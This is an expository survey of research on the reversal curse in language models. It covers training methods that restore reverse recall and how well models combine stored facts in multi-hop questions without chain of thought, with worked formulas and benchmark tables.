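The calculation at the start kept the token vectors fixed, so that all learning took place in W. If training can also move the vectors, a model can store a fact in a different way. Give each relation r its own matrix M_r, and score a source s and a target o by sᵀ M_r o. Transposing this product leaves its value unchanged:

sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s

If the matrix for "wife" is the transpose of the matrix for "husband", a model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob can also name Bob's wife. The relation matrices store the general rule, which the model can learn from other couples, and the vectors for Alice and Bob store the particular fact.

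Some networks do find this solution. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families, leaving out the "father" and "mother" facts for half of the families. The models differed in their amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All 27 fitted the training data perfectly, but those with little weight decay did badly on the missing facts. With more, some reached near-perfect accuracy and others still failed. In a successful model, the researchers could recover relation matrices of the kind just described from the middle layers with over 95 per cent accuracy, and transposing one gave its inverse. In a failed model, the matrices' accuracy stayed near the one in three expected from guessing within the right family. The task was much easier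 than recalling facts from ordinary text, because the sentences were bare triples and relatives shared a surname.

Sharing a fact between directions in this way requires the network to use the same vector for Bob when it reads his name as when it is about to produce it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that ordinary transformers don't do this. To remove the difficulty, they first gave every entity a single learnable vector in place of a name. Standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers then learned, with ordinary next-token training, to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These were the best scores at any point in training. When Wang and Sun replaced the single vectors with two-token names, like a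 first name and surname, accuracy was 0.0 per cent.

They conjecture two causes. One is inconsistency. A transformer forms its representation of an entity it reads in the lower layers, and its representation of an entity it is about to name in the upper layers, and nothing ties the two together. The same mismatch would affect two-hop questions, in which the bridge entity is the output of one lookup and the input to the next. The other cause is entanglement between entities with similar names. If a and b are the vectors that the network builds for two names, one training step changes a by

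Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss, and α and β are the activations that the two names produce in the layer below. The first term is the change that a needs. The second comes from b, and it grows with the overlap between α and β, so learning about one Smith disturbs what the network has stored about another.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the same vector it forms when it reads a name. It learned to reverse facts, but less well as they added layers or let more entities share each name token. In deeper versions, performance fell close to zero with only 20 entities per token. Giving each name its own memory slot, which removes the entanglement, improved the results considerably. The same memory slots did not help a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the first obstacle. The design works only because Wang and Sun specified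 where in the network the entity vectors would be, and they don't present it as a general solution.

### Which observations separate the accounts

The bias towards starting from names, which Lin and colleagues identified, cannot by itself explain the reversal curse. After training on description-first facts, models still failed open questions that gave them the name, even though they tend to start from names. The failure also occurs when both entities are names, as in the invented families. But the bias helps explain the odd multiple-choice results, and Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with books and their plots. They suggest that the bias reflects the order in which people usually present information.

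The objective and binding accounts both predict failure for ordinary names with next-token training. Their predictions differ when each entity has one vector. If next-token prediction were enough to cause the curse, Wang and Sun's simplified models and Kim and colleagues' successful ones should have failed too. However, Lv and colleagues restored reverse recall with ordinary names by changing the objective, without addressing binding. Most likely, a model can arrive at a reverse answer in two ways. Training can teach it directly by making the source entity something to predict, or the network can infer it from a general rule, which requires a consistent representation of each entity. Next-token training prevents the first, and multi-token names make the second harder.

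Results for names of different lengths offer some support for this. When Ma and colleagues applied their "A is A" method to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the model answered nearly all reverse questions about people whose names were one-token numbers, about half for two-token names, and about 10 per cent for three-token names. The order of prediction alone does not explain such a steep fall.

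The 24-layer network of Zhu, Huang and colleagues also had one token per entity, yet it did not learn to reverse facts. Its training data included only 140 pairs in both orders, whereas Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for three million steps. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested which.

The key-value account describes how a network stores a fact if it learns each direction separately, but it does not settle whether training could produce a shared representation instead.

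Models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt, which is consistent with all of these accounts. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'. The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", a model only has to produce a name already in its input. Attention can find the earlier mention of the film and copy the name beside it, so the weights need only a general copying procedure, not a link from the film to Barrington. The factorisation account predicts this success, because everything the model needs comes before the token it must predict. Next-token training rewards this kind of copying whenever a text states a fact and later repeats it in reverse.

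## Training methods that restore reverse recall

Researchers have raised reverse recall from near zero, in some cases to 99 per cent, by changing the training data or what the model must predict. If training ever made the model produce the answer being tested, a correct reply shows that the model learned that answer, but gives little evidence of what it could do with the original fact.

### Training on text written backwards

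Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but trained the model on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. Reversing the words turns "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time" into "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne". Entity-preserving reversal uses a program to detect names and keeps each name intact, which gives "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". Random segment reversal, which needs no name detector, cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words inside them.

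Either way, the model has to predict Barrington's name after the title of her film. Golovneva and colleagues compare backward text to a second language. The model can distinguish the two by their syntax, so the backward copies interfere little with ordinary text, and what it learns from one can carry over to the other.

Training on reversed text works reliably only if the words of the answer stay in their original order. On an artificial task with 10,000 pairs of made-up names, word reversal gave 95.8 per cent accuracy on reverse questions for two-word names, 16.9 per cent for three-word names and 2.0 per cent for five-word names. Entity-preserving reversal gave 100 per cent at every length, and ordinary training gave zero.

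In tests on invented biographies, the answers a model could recall depended closely on the word order of its training text. When a question listed all six details about a person, the model trained with entity-preserving reversal gave the right full name 99.0 per cent of the time, but the right last name alone only 0.3 per cent of the time. The model trained with word reversal scored 0.0 per cent on full names and 99.3 per cent on last names, because reversing text word by word puts the last name first. Neither model could identify a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the details, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model associates it with the details as a group.

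The team also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on facts about invented celebrities. When the facts gave the name first, reverse accuracy was 0.0 per cent with ordinary training, 89.7 per cent with entity-preserving reversal and 99.0 per cent with reversal in random segments of up to 25 tokens. When the facts gave the description first, the model had to recall a whole description in the reverse test. Entity-preserving reversal scrambles descriptions, and it raised accuracy only from 4.0 to 6.0 per cent, while random-segment reversal raised it to 70.0 per cent.

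To measure the downside, Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, which takes as much computation as ordinary training on two trillion. They compared it with a compute-matched model that saw two trillion tokens and a data-matched model that saw the same trillion tokens once, both trained only forwards. To test reverse recall, they gave each model the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the celebrity.

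| Pre-training | Celebrity from parent, one attempt | Celebrity from parent, best of ten | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only, compute-matched | 0.9% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| Forwards only, data-matched | 0.8% | 3.2% | 47.5% |
| Both directions, names kept intact in 5% of reversed text | 3.6% | 10.4% | 47.6% |
| Both directions, random segments | 1.6% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

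Reverse training beat both forward-only models on the reverse questions, though all the scores were low because the model was small. On the standard benchmarks, the random-segment version did better than the data-matched model but slightly worse than the compute-matched one. Backward copies are therefore most useful to a developer who will run out of text before computing power. Detecting names took so much computation that the researchers did it for only 5 per cent of the reversed data and used word reversal for the rest.

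Golovneva and colleagues found that training on a trillion tokens with backward text did not make new facts reversible. They fine-tuned the model from the third row in the ordinary way on celebrity facts that put the name first, and its reverse accuracy was 0.0 per cent. Adding backward copies of the new facts raised it to 78.3 per cent.

Training on reversed copies of text can also teach models false reversals. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what comes before or after B. A model also trained on unmarked copies with the entities in reverse order answered about 54 per cent of questions correctly and made a wrong inference on 44 per cent. With markers around the reversed text, the model made no wrong inferences.

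Reverse training teaches the model the answer because Barrington's name follows her film in the backward copy. This is level 4 on the four-level scale introduced earlier. It is easier than writing out reversed facts by hand because a simple program can produce the copies without processing their meaning.

### Letting a model write out the inferences

A model can usually reverse a fact that it has just read in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this ability to produce training data. They gave a language model each training sentence and asked it to write rephrasings and inferences, with worked examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second version, the model read the whole training set and wrote out what followed from each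 document in combination with the others. They then added all this text to the fine-tuning data.

They compared three conditions, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on the original documents, and in the second, on the original documents plus the inferences. In the third, called in-context learning, they put the documents in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options. This removes the help that listed options gave in the multiple-choice tests of Lin and colleagues.

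On the invented celebrities, in-context learning was almost perfect and augmented fine-tuning did about as well. Ordinary fine-tuning scored close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four names. Its training data also included celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, and the model always chose those celebrities' names, whatever the question described, because it had been trained to produce them.

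The other tests gave less extreme results:

- **Reversing comparisons.** The models learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In-context learning beat ordinary fine-tuning by a smaller margin than on the celebrities, and augmented fine-tuning did better still.
- **Syllogisms.** The models learned pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word association gives the right answer for some forms of syllogism. In-context learning was much better, and augmentation again improved on it.
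- **A web of related facts.** Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial hierarchy of 110 categories, with nonsense words in place of terms such as "dog" and "mammal". Ordinary fine-tuning managed some reversals, possibly because other facts in the training set supported the same conclusions. Augmentation helped further, but all methods struggled with categories about which the training set gave only one fact.

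Splitting augmented documents into single sentences also improved fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text already makes likely. For example, when a reversed fact comes directly after the original, the model can copy the name from a few words earlier.

The method takes extra computation during training and depends on a model that reasons well from its prompt. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse in context than after ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, though augmentation still helped it. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's in-context scores fell sharply. Reading the whole training set at once is also feasible only when the set is small.

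Augmentation trains the model on new text that states the reverse answer. Unlike in reverse training, the model works out that answer itself, given the original sentence and a request to draw inferences. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as making information already in the data more accessible. The result is evidence that a model can reverse a fact while reading it and store the reversed fact, but not that the weights held the reversed fact before the second round of training.

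### Objectives that predict in both directions

Blank-filling changes what the model has to predict and leaves the text unchanged. Lv and colleagues, whose experiments with GLM showed that the training objective matters, also adapted Llama, a model built for next-token prediction. Their method, BICO, lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones during training. Llama had not been trained to attend to later tokens, so BICO encodes their distance as if they came earlier. It blanks out 15 per cent of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. Half the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction so that the model can still write, and at test time the model reads from left to right as usual.

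On name-first facts about celebrities, BICO raised reverse accuracy from 0 to 68.3 per cent with Llama-7B and from 0 to 71.7 per cent with Llama-13B, with no loss on forward questions. It failed on description-first facts, where it made the right description more probable, but rarely probable enough for the model to give it as the answer. Gains on other backward tasks were small. On maths problems that state the result and ask for one of the starting quantities, accuracy rose from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent.

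Kitouni and colleagues found that reverse recall depends heavily on the share of tokens blanked out in training. If the share is always 15 per cent, a model rarely has to restore a long name without seeing part of it. In their artificial retrieval task, a model trained at a fixed rate scored about 20 per cent in both directions, while one trained at a random rate for each text scored 100 per cent. On 10,000 invented biographies, the random rate also let a model recover full names from birth dates 68 per cent of the time. Reverse training failed at this task, though in a test with ten times as many people. Random blanking sometimes leaves the date as one of the few visible details, which may explain the difference. Reverse accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100 per cent, so the method needs much more training.

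Another approach keeps left-to-right attention but puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence, and trains the model to predict the complete one. The model has then already read the rest of the sentence before it has to write "Daphne Barrington". Coda-Forno and colleagues used this method to raise Gemma 3 4B's reverse accuracy on the celebrities from near zero to 45.0 per cent. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model designed to fill in blanks, reached 86.4 per cent.

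Masked diffusion models use random blanking throughout their training. In the one-layer model of Jeon and colleagues, described earlier, this helps with reverse questions because both word orders use the same stored link Y(A,B), multiplied by the blank's attention to B. Suppose the model trains on "[blank] is B" and currently gives A the probability p. One step of size η changes the stored quantity by

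ΔY(A,B) = η α_f (1 − p)

where α_f is the attention to B in this forward arrangement. In "B is [blank]", the same stored quantity counts with a different attention weight, α_r, so the score of A there rises by

η α_f α_r (1 − p)

This change is positive as long as the blank's attention weight on B is above zero in both arrangements. The corresponding change was zero in the small next-token model described earlier.

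Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer models trained on pairs of letters such as d and D, always with the lowercase letter first. Given only the capital in the reversed position, diffusion models restored the lowercase letter 34 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on sequence length, while next-token models scored 0.00 per cent. Reverse accuracy also depended on how the network represented position. It was above 99 per cent with a scheme that only adds a distance penalty to attention, which leaves forward and reverse attention closely matched. It fell to between 12 and 28 per cent when the network mixed position into the stored content, so that Y was no longer the same in both arrangements.

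Larger diffusion models still fail many reverse questions. *DiffER* tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, after it had learned 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model correctly answered 92.0 per cent of "Who is A's parent?" questions but only 46.7 per cent of "Who is B's child?" questions. Some of the correct reverse answers may come from earlier training, because the pairs include real people such as Johnny Depp and his daughter. On companies and their chief executives, LLaDA scored 83.7 per cent forwards and less than 0.4 per cent in reverse.

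Part of the failure is unrelated to direction, since LLaDA correctly answered only 24.5 per cent of questions phrased as "Whose child is A?", which only rewords the request for A's parent. The paper names three causes: the model restores long names in fragments, the data favour one direction, and nothing in the training links "parent" to "child". It proposes blanking out whole names, adding reversed versions of 200 of the facts, and adding 200 examples that require the model to fill in the inverse relation.

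Reverse accuracy rose only slightly, from 46.7 to 49.8 per cent on parents and from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent on companies. If the test covered all 1,513 parent-child pairs, as the percentages suggest, the gain on parents is about 47 pairs, even though the training data included the reversed facts for 200 pairs.

Lv and colleagues object that adding reversed data merely encourages a model to memorise it. A similar criticism applies to their own training objective. No training sentence states the reversed fact, but filling the blank in "[blank] is the director of A Journey Through Time" makes the model produce Barrington's name from her film. The model still has to generalise to giving that answer in a different position and, for some facts, with a different relation word. That is a smaller generalisation than inferring the reverse from forward recall alone, so the method is close to level 4.

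### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues' identity bridge method adds "A is A" statements, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the forward facts. A simplified case shows how these statements, which carry no information, can make a one-layer transformer learn the reverse links.

Take one couple, Alice and Bob. The network scores a possible answer by adding a weight for the person named in the question and a weight for the relation. The weights for people form a small matrix:

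| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | a | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | b |

Learning that Alice's husband is Bob pushes the lower-left weight up, here to 1. The reverse question needs x. Because the network builds this matrix as a product of two others, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm is

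√(sum of the squared entries + 2 · |determinant|)

When training includes only forward facts, a and b stay at zero. The norm is then √(1 + x² + 2|x|) = 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the network doesn't learn the reverse link. Adding identity statements increases a and b. If both equal 1, the norm becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so training favours learning the reverse link. Alice and Bob now both cue the same couple, and the relation determines which partner the network names.

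Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. For each couple, the model learned to answer "The name of Alice's husband is?" with "Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with "Alice", and "The name of Bob is?" with "Bob". The test question was "The wife of Bob is?". Accuracy reached about 50 per cent, both on couples and on a version with parents and children, compared with zero after training on forward facts alone.

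The method is sensitive to the wording of the training data and to the training settings. When the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the sentence about Alice's husband's wife, the model never learned to reverse. It often learned to copy the name in the question instead, and answered that Bob's wife is Bob about 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the forward fact six times helped a great deal. Accuracy was 12 per cent with weight decay set to 0.15, 55 per cent at 0.30 and 33 per cent at 0.45. The researchers used the best of these settings in their main experiments, so the 50 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic.

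Of the four remedies, this one comes closest to not teaching the answer. The model practises writing "Alice", but only when her name is already in the question. No training example gives "Bob" and "wife" and requires "Alice", so a correct answer depends on the stored forward fact. This is level 3 access, though for at most half of the couples under the main set-up.

### One stored fact or two

Most of the evidence suggests that models do not store one fact that they can use in both directions. If they did, learning or changing the forward version would also change the reverse. Wang and Sun argue that reversed data and two-way objectives avoid the problem by requiring less generalisation from the model. Reverse pre-training did not make new facts reversible, which supports their view, because a general ability to reverse facts should have carried over to new ones.

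Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model must be trained to predict a fact's source entity before it can recall the fact in reverse, and that its internal representations of the two directions stay far apart. For BERT-style models, this training was necessary but not always enough. On a task with single-token entities, these models reversed facts reliably only if training masked the target as well as the source.

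Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which the model read "A > B" many times but never had to restore B. It then scored 0 per cent on the forward question, although B had been in its input at every training step. This result may matter for chatbots, because developers often train them to predict only the answers in example conversations. A fact that appears only in the users' questions could influence an answer without the model learning to recall it.

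Editing a fact in one direction leaves the reverse answer unchanged, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* identifies a reason. In the first layer, attention carries the wording of the relation into the state of whichever entity is visible. Questions that name Alice and questions that name Bob therefore produce different keys, which the feed-forward layers look up separately. The paper's editing method starts from one statement, blanks out parts of it to imitate questions from both sides, and stores a value for each direction. On a standard editing test, this raised reverse accuracy from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream, another diffusion model. Published editing methods designed for next-token models raised it by less than three points.

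The successful models learned more than a crude association between two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave them the prompt "B > …", for which A, B's partner in training, would be the wrong answer. The models never answered A, although they did when the prompt used the inverse relation. They had learned when a reversal was valid from facts shown in both directions. The researchers accept that, judged by behaviour, this could count as the kind of generalisation that the reversal curse seemed to rule out, and they treat the number of stored entries as a question of implementation.

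It still matters in practice whether a model stores a fact as one entry or as two, one for each direction. If it stores two, a developer who corrects the fact in one direction can leave the old version in the other, and every fact needs its own reverse training.

Of the remedies here, only the identity bridge might store a fact as a single entry that serves both directions. In the example of Alice and Bob, the finished matrix contains four equal weights that one pair of vectors can generate, so changing those vectors would change the forward and reverse answers together. It is harder to tell whether the Llama model's correct answers also rest on a shared structure, because separate entries for each direction could produce the same accuracy. One could test this by editing the fine-tuned model to give Alice a new husband and then asking who the new husband's wife is.

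## How often models can combine two facts they know

Models fail many two-hop questions when they have to answer immediately, even if they can answer both single questions and neither step reverses the trained order. For example, asking for the wife of the performer of "Imagine" requires going from the song to Lennon, then from Lennon to his wife. How often models fail depends on the model, the kind of bridge entity (here, Lennon), and whether the test rules out other ways of reaching the right answer.

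### Measuring the gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defined the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. As a formula:

gap = 1 − (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both single facts right)

Suppose two imaginary models answer the same 1,000 two-hop questions, along with the single questions behind them.

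| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, two-hop answer right | 180 | 360 |
| Two-hop answer right, but a single fact wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Raw two-hop accuracy | 21% | 39% |
| Compositionality gap | 55% | 55% |

The larger model's raw score is nearly twice as high, but only because it knows more facts. Each model combines two facts 45 per cent of the time when it knows both. The raw score also includes 30 answers that the model probably reached without combining the two facts, since it got at least one of them wrong.

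The size of the gap also depends on which questions are counted. As a share of all 1,000 questions, it would be 22 per cent for the smaller model and 44 per cent for the larger one, which would make the smaller model look better at combining facts even though it knew fewer of them.

### Whether larger models close it

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and reported that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Later results support a weaker version of that claim. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on 18 tasks. Some were factual, such as finding the birth year of a book's author or the capital of a landmark's country. Others involved arithmetic, manipulating strings of letters, or finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. Each prompt contained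 ten worked examples and then an input, such as a book title, with no question spelling out the two steps.

Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed 20 to 100 per cent of the questions whose separate steps it could do. Across tasks, there was zero correlation between how often it could do the steps and how often it could combine them.

To compare model sizes, Khandelwal and Pavlick used four of the tasks, with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 per cent at 405 billion. For OLMo 2, another family of open models, it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32 billion. The gains became smaller with each increase in size, and there was none between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. That last comparison is slightly uneven because the larger model had also been instruction-tuned,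 or trained to follow requests.

Press and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong for small models but about right for large ones. But neither study directly replicates the other. One of the four tasks in the size comparison was adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and another was translating a word's opposite, so some of the fall may reflect better arithmetic or vocabulary rather than a better ability to combine stored facts.

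Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models allowed to write out up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning with models of the same generation that do not write out reasoning. The gap was smaller for the reasoning models, at 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 against 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and 18 per cent for o4-mini against 49 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to explain why its improvement over GPT-4o was larger.

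### Right answers that skip the bridge

The compositionality gap counts every correct two-hop answer as a success, even if the model took a shortcut that didn't use both facts. The truncated prompts of Biran and colleagues detect answers guessed from part of the question, but they can miss answers that come from a direct association with the question's full wording.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) also tried to rule out direct associations. One of their examples asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could give that answer without knowing either fact, because Johansson is American and many texts mention her and the country together.

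They therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched large public text collections for documents containing both entities. They also removed questions that a model could guess or answer from a partial match. The search can't rule out documents that only the developer has, but this filter is much stricter than checking whether the model knows each fact separately.

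Without chain of thought, the best models combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. An average over both kinds of question would mostly reflect how many of each the test contained. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes failures on two-hop questions as unstable across domains and settings.

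Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for shortcuts in Llama 3 3B by applying the logit lens to questions it answered correctly. They checked whether the intermediate answer rose towards the top of the list of predicted tokens before the final answer did. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared first. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the director almost never appeared. In 82 per cent of examples, the trace of the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong.

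They then looked for a property of the tasks that would predict the difference. For each task, they fitted one fixed vector to add to the input's vector so that the sum was close to the final answer's vector. The better this worked, the less trace of a bridge they found, and the relationship accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks. The model seems able to go from film to year in one step, skipping the director. However, the logit lens can miss a bridge that is there, so the missing trace doesn't prove this.

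A direct route can be just as accurate. Across tasks, the strength of the bridge's trace was only weakly related to how often the model was right. But the route matters when a fact changes. If a model has stored "Yoko Ono" as the answer to the whole question about "Imagine", it will still give that answer after a developer edits the song's performer.

### Questions joined by a number

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on a dataset that avoids shortcuts by joining unrelated facts through a number. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would mention Tesla and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct association between them.

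Every question starts with something that produces a whole number:

- the atomic number of an element
- the age at which a famous person died
- the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own lower house
- the answer to a trivia question, such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote

A template then uses the number to look up something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that was that number in the order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. The awards include Miss America, the four Oscars for acting and several Nobel prizes, restricted to years with a single winner. Other templates cover a state's motto, flower or number of counties, and the year or day of the month an award winner was born. Combining templates gives questions with three or four hops, such as one about the flower of the state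 whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death.

Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent, and he took the same precaution with the intermediate steps. He also avoided phrases that practically name their answer. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday would be closer to one hop than two.

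Greenblatt tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the single steps to check that failures came from combining facts. It scored 99.7 per cent on these steps, and 96.8 per cent on the full questions with written reasoning. Greenblatt did not run this check on the other models, so their scores, especially those of older models, may be low partly because the models did not know some of the facts. The reported figures are raw scores rather than compositionality gaps.

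The models had to answer immediately, and an answer was marked wrong if any other words came before it. Greenblatt included 10 worked examples in the prompt for most models and 20 for Google's Gemini models.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The table gives each model's best score across three kinds of prompt, two of which added text with no new information. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

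Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. But the overall improvement since GPT-4 is large, especially given that joining facts through a number resembles the hardest case in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where a year linked the two facts.

If a model failed independently at each join, its three-hop score should be roughly the square of its two-hop score. This predicts 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 34, and about 10 per cent for Opus 4, which scored 7. The same rule predicts about 22 per cent for Gemini on four hops, but it scored near chance. This suggests that something other than accumulating errors stops it, perhaps a limit on how many dependent lookups it can do in one pass. The comparison is rough because the mix of templates differs between question lengths.

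Accuracy also depended on which facts the questions used. When Greenblatt kept only facts that seemed especially well known, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 per cent. Greenblatt suggests that Gemini's accuracy may have fallen because the restricted set left out questions about award winners, which Gemini is unusually good at recalling.

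### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The scores of 60 and 31 per cent come from prompts with filler tokens, which add length but no information. Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

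Counting to 300 gives the network at least 300 extra positions at which to run its layers before it must answer, though it adds no information about Tesla or radon. Attention lets the answer's position use whatever the network computed at those positions, but an ordinary transformer still has the same number of layers in sequence. The extra positions could, for example, let the model look up several candidate facts at once or retry the same lookup. Greenblatt's tests measured the gain but did not establish whether either of these produces it.

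Repeating the question several times worked about as well, and accuracy rose smoothly with the number of repeats or the length of the filler. This is level 2 access on the four-level scale introduced earlier, although the model writes no intermediate step. It also makes the phrase "without chain of thought" imprecise, since a model that fails a question asked once may pass when the question is repeated five times.

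The Gemini results are also uncertain because Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of the model's reply to make it answer at once and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up could have lowered the scores, or raised them if the model sometimes reasoned and the service that relayed its responses failed to report it. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate for this reason at a little under 10 per cent. Gemini still failed four-hop questions, which are easy with reasoning, and scored about the same with a limit of 20 tokens per reply as with a much higher one. Both results are evidence against hidden reasoning.

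### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao turned the prediction into questions on Manifold, a forecasting site. One was whether a model would be able, by 2026, to add uranium's atomic number to Leonhard Euler's age at death. In a harder version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube.

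Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also always got it right when given ten worked examples or five copies of the question. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80 per cent of the time with filler tokens and 20 per cent without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes.

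The two questions test different abilities. In the easier one, neither fact depends on the other, so a network can look up uranium's number and Euler's age at the same time and then add them. The harder question requires another lookup that cannot begin until the sum is ready. Greenblatt built a larger set of questions of each kind, and the results show how much difference the dependent step makes:

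| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The easier question is weak evidence against Gao's broader claim, because a model can answer it correctly without using one recalled fact to find another. Gemini's success on the harder question is stronger evidence, though a score of 36 per cent on similar questions suggests that this one was easier for it than most. The number of faces on a cube is easy to recall and a small number to add.

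The forecast also didn't specify how much help a model is allowed. Greenblatt thinks the original terms probably exclude worked examples in the prompt, but without them it was hard to stop Gemini from reasoning. Opus 4.5 answered the question about uranium without examples or repetition of the question. Across the larger set of sums, it scored 64.7 per cent without either and 84.7 per cent when Greenblatt repeated each question five times. Subramani, who ran a separate test in September 2026, found that one of Gao's markets was still unresolved and that traders put the probability at 68 per cent.

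### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact a question could need, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year. When the prompt included these tables and repeated the question, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. With the tables, the model can answer by matching strings in the prompt, without recalling any facts.

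*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) made the comparison with open models. It used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, with 200 chains of each length. The facts came from 30 relations that have only one answer, such as a film's director or a person's father. A chain counted towards a model's score on stored facts only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact in it, so these results measure the compositionality gap directly. All the models ran with reasoning switched off.

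DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models, correctly answered between 37 and 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, leaving a gap of 36 to 63 per cent even though they knew every fact. On questions with four or more hops, they got at most 12 per cent right. A model with an independent 64 per cent chance of making each of the three joins in a four-hop question would have got about 26 per cent right, so accuracy again fell faster than it would if errors were independent.

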